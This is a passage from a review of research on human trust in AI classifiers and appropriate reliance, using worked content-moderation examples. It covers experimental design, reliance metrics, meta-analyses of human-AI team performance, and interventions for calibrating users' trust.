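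Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They reviewed 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 had adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. Excluding participants who fail an attention check is one common example. Lu and Yin did something similar in their third experiment by analysing only the people who had agreed with the model on eight dates or fewer.

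The switch fraction involves selection too, because it counts only cases where the user first disagreed with the classifier. When users are wrong, a more accurate classifier disagrees with them more often, and they may feel least sure in those cases. Users might therefore switch more often with the more accurate classifier even if they trusted it no more than a less accurate one. Researchers can avoid this by showing all participants the same outputs in the part of the experiment that measures reliance, as Yin and colleagues did in their speed-dating study.

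It is safest to ask about experience and personality before the treatment, so that the treatment can't affect the answers. But Blackwell et al. warn that asking first can prime people, changing how they respond to the treatment. A moderator who has just answered six questions about whether technology is reliable may watch a classifier more critically. Asking about years of experience is unlikely to have this effect, and a platform can get that information from its staff records. For personality, researchers could ask a random half of the participants before the treatment and the rest afterwards, then check whether the results differ.

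### A design that separates accuracy, agreement and experience

An experiment could separate the three influences by assigning all of them at random. To vary experience, a random half of a platform's new moderators would first practise for a month without the classifier, as suggested earlier, and learn the right answer to each post. All the moderators would then judge 20 training posts and see a classifier's verdict after each judgement. The researchers would choose posts on which most people in a pilot gave the right answer 14 times out of 20, and script four classifiers:

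| Classifier's accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Both right | Only the classifier right | Only the majority right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 60% | 90% | 12 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 14 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Lu and Yin's second experiment also varied accuracy and agreement independently, but not experience. Adding experience complicates the design because practice makes moderators more accurate and so changes how often they agree with each classifier. The pilot should therefore include practised and unpractised moderators, and the researchers should keep only the posts on which both groups mostly give the same answers.

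After the training posts, moderators would see the classifier's overall accuracy but not which verdicts were right. If they learned the answer to each post, they would also see the classifiers that disagreed with them more often correct more of their mistakes, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of those corrections. Moderators would then rate their trust in the classifier, and afterward judge a new set of posts before and after seeing its output. Everyone would see the same outputs for these posts, half of them wrong.

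To measure reliance, the researchers would mainly count how many final decisions matched the classifier's output and subtract the number of first judgements that did. This measure uses every post, so it avoids selecting only those where moderators first disagreed with the classifier. Moderators would also estimate the classifier's accuracy, but the researchers would analyse that estimate as an outcome and not adjust for it.

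Such an experiment needs enough posts as well as enough people. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that conventional sample-size calculations ignore variation between stimuli, which here are the posts. With 240 people making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points between two halves of their sample. Detecting a difference of the same size between experienced moderators' response to accuracy and other participants' would take about four times as many people.

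### What to report

Readers can judge a model of trust or reliance much better if the researchers publish:

- the numbers of people, cases and decisions, since each limits a different kind of conclusion
- the full equation, including which effects could vary between people or cases, and the estimated spread of those terms
- predicted probabilities or ratings alongside the odds ratios, with confidence intervals
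- when they measured each predictor, and in particular whether agreement came from judgements made before the user saw the output
- how strongly the predictors were correlated with one another
- every exclusion, whether it happened before or after the treatment, and the results with nobody excluded
- which analyses they had planned in advance and how many others they tried

Because Tutul and colleagues published most of their equations and a table of each annotator's personality scores, readers can see that the results rest on 11 people and that both papers probably describe the same 11.

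## When trust is well calibrated and how to bring it about

When a moderator and a classifier disagree about a post and there are only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right. The moderator should follow the classifier if it is likelier than they are to be right about that post. Suppose the moderator is 60% sure that a post is harmless and the classifier flags it with a confidence score of 80%. If both figures are calibrated and the two make unrelated errors, the odds that the classifier is right are

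(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.12 = 2.7 to 1

The classifier has a 73% chance of being right, so the moderator should follow the flag. A moderator who was 90% sure should keep their own answer, because by the same calculation the classifier would have only a 31% chance of being right.

The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If leaving up a threat does ten times as much harm as removing a harmless post, the moderator should remove any post with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being a threat, even if they and the classifier both think it is probably harmless.

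Trust can be calibrated to a classifier's overall accuracy or to how likely each output is to be right. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of English posts and 55% of Swahili ones, and a moderator sees equal numbers of each. If the moderator gives every verdict a 75% chance of being right, their trust matches the classifier's overall accuracy but is too low for English posts and too high for Swahili ones. Trust that matches overall accuracy is enough for deciding whether to use the classifier at all. For the moderator and classifier together to make better decisions than either could alone, the moderator also needs to tell which outputs are likely to be right.

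### The two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that measure how well users judge when to rely on an AI. Both count only cases where the user and the AI disagreed at first.

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the user corrects by switching to the AI's answer / all wrong first answers for which the AI was right
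- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the user keeps / all right first answers for which the AI was wrong

Moderator A, from the earlier example, judged 100 posts, disagreed with the classifier on 30 and switched to its answer on 18 of those. Suppose a panel later establishes the right answers:

| | Posts | Moderator A's final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 63 | 63 |
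| Only the classifier right | 20 | 14 |
| Only the moderator right | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

Moderator A's relative AI reliance is 14 / 20 = 70%, and their relative self-reliance is 6 / 10 = 60%. They would have got 73 posts right alone, and they got 83 right with the classifier's help. But the classifier was also right about 83 posts, so the platform would have had as many correct decisions without the moderator. Perfect reliance would have produced 93 correct decisions.

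To beat the classifier, a moderator must save more posts by holding firm than they lose by refusing good advice:

relative self-reliance × posts where only the moderator is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × posts where only the classifier is right

For Moderator A, both sides equal 6. Schemmer and colleagues say that users rely on an AI appropriately only if the user and the AI together outperform each of them alone, so Moderator A narrowly fails to meet this condition.

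Neither rate means much without the other. A moderator who ignored the content of posts and switched in a random 60% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of about 60% and a relative self-reliance of about 40%. If a moderator can't tell good advice from bad, their two rates always add up to about 100%, and their final accuracy falls between their unaided accuracy and the classifier's. Moderator A's rates add up to 130%, so they can tell the difference to some extent.

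In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 72% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also kept their own answer about 70% of the time when the AI was right, so they rejected good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

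Other participants also saw the words behind each verdict highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39% (p = 0.05), while their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69% (p = 0.54). Their accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after the advice, whereas the other group's fell by 1.6 (p = 0.02 for the difference). Because half of the advice was wrong, switching more often at random would not have made them more accurate. The highlights therefore probably helped people choose when to switch, though the gain was small.

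Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten took an older approach that counts every case, including those where the user and the AI agreed from the start. The choice makes a large difference to Moderator A's results:

| | Counting all posts | Counting only initial disagreements |
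|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Under-reliance | 6 of 83 (7%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The older approach makes over-reliance look worse because it includes seven posts the moderator would have got wrong anyway, and makes under-reliance look better because it includes 63 posts on which the moderator already agreed with a correct output.

### How often people and AI outperform the better of the two

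Moderator A's tie with the classifier is better than the average result in published experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks where people chose from fixed options, as users of classifiers do, the shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

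The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

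Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems. People who revise only some of their answers will stay fairly close to their own accuracy, so they lose little accuracy by not following the AI more often when they are the better judge, but a lot when the AI is better.

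Showing the AI's explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. The overall shortfall may also have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor by the same team that AI agents update automatically, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The new analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it can't show whether people now work better with those. The 0.35 figure also comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others didn't test the AI alone.

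Unlike the earlier analysis, the 2026 one found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). The analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if explanations caused the improvement, people may just have followed a better-performing AI more often.

### What poor reliance costs

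A user can go wrong by following the classifier too often or by following it on the wrong cases, and a count of wrong decisions doesn't distinguish the two. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems by comparing the user with an ideal user who faces the same cases. The ideal user knows how likely the human and the AI each are to be right, given everything visible about a case, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be accuracy or a score that weights some mistakes more than others.

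The calculation uses four scores:

1. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
2. The benchmark is the ideal user's score.
3. The constrained benchmark is the ideal user's score if they had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real user did.
4. The last score is the real user's own.

Two losses follow from these scores, both expressed as shares of the possible gain, which is the benchmark minus the baseline:

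- Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / possible gain
- Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − real user's score) / possible gain

For Moderator A, the baseline is 83. An ideal user who could always tell whether the moderator or the classifier was right would switch on 20 posts and score 93. If the ideal user could switch only 18 times, as Moderator A did, they would make every switch on a post where the classifier was right and score 91. The reliance loss is then (93 − 91) / 10 = 20%, and the discrimination loss is (91 − 83) / 10 = 80%. Moderator A switched about as often as they should have, but too often on the wrong posts.

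Nobody can always tell who is right, though. Suppose the only clue is whether a post contains slang. When the moderator and the classifier disagree, the classifier is right on 14 of the 16 posts without slang and six of the 14 with it. An ideal user would follow it only on posts without slang:

| | Can always tell who is right | Can see only whether there is slang |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | 83 |
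| Benchmark | 93 | 85 |
| Ideal number of switches | 20 | 16 |
| Constrained benchmark (18 switches) | 91 | 84.7 |
| Moderator A's score | 83 | 83 |
| Reliance loss | 20% | 14% |
| Discrimination loss | 80% | 86% |

With only this clue, no one could improve on the classifier by more than two posts in 100. Guo and colleagues say that users over-rely on an AI if they follow it in more disagreements than the ideal user would, and under-rely if they follow it in fewer. With 18 switches, Moderator A therefore under-relies on the classifier if they can always tell who is right, but over-relies on it if slang is the only clue. Under this definition, it isn't over-reliance to follow the classifier for good reasons and be wrong through bad luck.

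Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people looked for fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together outperform either alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as good as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance caused very little of the loss in performance, most of which came from people following the AI on the wrong questions.

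These results used a benchmark that assumes the right answer to every case can be known, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. If those conclusions are right, the people answering law-school questions needed help telling which of the AI's answers to doubt, and a general message to trust it more or to trust it less would have done little for them.

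### Five introductions to a skin-lesion classifier

Introducing users to a classifier's strengths and weaknesses before they start is a cheap way to try to calibrate their trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, using a classifier that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Participants first learned the common warning signs of melanoma and how the system worked. They were then randomly assigned to one of five introductions:

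- no example predictions
- two predictions about which the classifier was confident
- two about which it was unsure
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot

Each participant then judged one of five sets of 15 cases, also chosen at random. Every case included a photograph of a skin lesion, a melanoma score, a map of the areas that influenced that score, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the classifier's training images. Each set included correct and incorrect predictions for both melanomas and harmless moles, but the classifier's accuracy differed between sets.

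For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus. Participants also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the 15 cases. They never learned which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six benchmarks, such as the classifier's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases. They averaged each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so the measure tests whether trust fitted the classifier's general performance, not whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

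Disclosing the classifier's limitations affected only the case-by-case ratings. People who saw the demonstration differed significantly in calibration from those who saw no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, such as propensity to trust. Whether the examples showed high or low classifier confidence made no difference.

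The evidence for disclosure is weaker than this suggests. People who saw the limitations trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67. Disclosure may therefore have brought trust closer to some benchmarks just by raising it. If so, it would have made calibration worse for a less accurate classifier. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same mix of examples without the demonstration. Their trust was only two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

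Participants did not steadily improve with practice, and without feedback they had little to learn from. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this decline was no longer significant after controlling for the introductions. Models of how calibration changed over the 15 cases did not fit reliably.

The set of cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introductions explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases influenced people more than the introductions did. However, the benchmark for good calibration also differed between sets. Participants who answered 70 every time would have looked well calibrated if their classifier was 73% accurate, but not if it was 53% accurate. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained a further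 5.4%. This suggests that the cases affected trust, but perhaps not much more than the introductions did.

### Judging first, explanations and knowing who is likelier to be right

In their review, Raees and Papangelis sorted common interventions by whether they improved appropriate reliance. Making people think before accepting advice helped, as did second opinions. Showing the AI's uncertainty, similar past examples or the features behind a verdict had no clear effect. Each of these judgements rests on only a few experiments, and some are debatable. For example, they count second opinions as a success partly because of *Does More Advice Help?*, even though it found no significant change in appropriate reliance.

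The evidence on having people judge before they see the AI's answer is also mixed. This reduced over-reliance in a study by Buçinca and colleagues but increased it in one by Spillner and colleagues. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when shown before the reviews. This supports letting people form their own view first, though the shoppers weren't checking a classifier.

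Asking users to judge a case before they see the AI's answer may help some more than others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people gave their own answer and the AI's answer differed. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, reduced their odds of switching to the AI's by 42%, after adjusting for whether each answer was right. Judging first lets users weigh their own confidence against the AI's output, which is useful only if they tend to be more confident when they are right.

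Explanations often change how much people follow an AI without making them better at choosing when to follow it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the features behind the AI's decision, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation.

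The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues found something similar. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39). Because the AI was usually right, following it more often would have raised appropriate reliance even if participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate reliance with the quality of decisions, and the difference matters in this experiment.

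Users could choose better if they knew how likely both they and the classifier were to be right. A confidence score gives them only half of this information, and people are often poor judges of their own accuracy. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated both. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the system estimated each participant's chance of being right in four steps:

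1. The participant judged 20 cases alone.
2. The system inferred simple rules that would reproduce those judgements.
3. The participant corrected any rules that didn't match how they thought.
4. For each new case, the system applied the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often they gave the right one.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, this method identified 76% of the cases where only one of the two was right, compared with 67% for a method that used only the AI's confidence.

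The main experiment had 289 valid participants, who judged 20 more cases in one of five ways. The AI alone was 70% accurate.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and confidence score | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after judging first if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
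| An explanation, with the AI's answer hidden if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three designs that used both estimates did better than the AI or unaided people. Only the design that varied the order was significantly more accurate than showing a confidence score (p = 0.027), though the other two fell just short of significance (p = 0.078 for each). People improved mainly by following wrong advice less often. They followed correct advice about as often as those who saw a confidence score, perhaps because they already got most of those cases right by themselves. When the AI's answer was hidden, people missed correct advice that would have helped them.

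This evidence is stronger than the evidence for disclosing limitations or for always asking users to judge first, because it shows more accurate decisions and not just different ratings. But the improvement was only about one extra correct decision in 20, in a single experiment with crowdworkers. Most of the participants' ratings, including trust, did not differ significantly between designs, so a questionnaire would not have shown the benefit.

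A platform could estimate each moderator's accuracy from past decisions that senior reviewers have checked, without asking moderators to write down their rules. It would need enough checked decisions for each kind of post and would have to update the estimates as moderators improve and the classifier changes.

### When there may be no right answer

All these measures assume that someone can eventually say who was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied trust calibration to many decisions where no one can. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the AI's accuracy, but distance was only one consideration, and waiting or turning back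 might have been wiser than taking either path.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes three assumptions:

- There is a known right answer against which to judge the AI.
- The user's goals stay the same, although using an AI may change what the user wants.
- The user already knows all the options and what matters in choosing between them.

They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and those that don't "large-world". In their view, Guo and colleagues' method works only for small-world problems because it needs a fixed payoff for each outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer.

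Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and many classification tasks are well defined. A biopsy can establish whether a mole is a melanoma, and a student either graduates or drops out. The categories are fixed in advance, and users usually know what they are looking for. The objection is therefore little reason to abandon calibration for such tasks, although users may learn the right answer late or have to get it from experts who disagree.

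The objection matters more once the user has to act on the label. A biopsy can settle whether a classifier was right to call a mole suspicious, but whether to remove a doubtful mole also depends on how much the patient minds a scar or months of worry. In content moderation, a panel can likewise decide whether a post breaks a written rule against harassment, and a platform can use the panel's decisions to check whether moderators follow the classifier when they should. But those decisions can't show whether the rule is good, or whether the moderator should have warned the author instead of removing the post.
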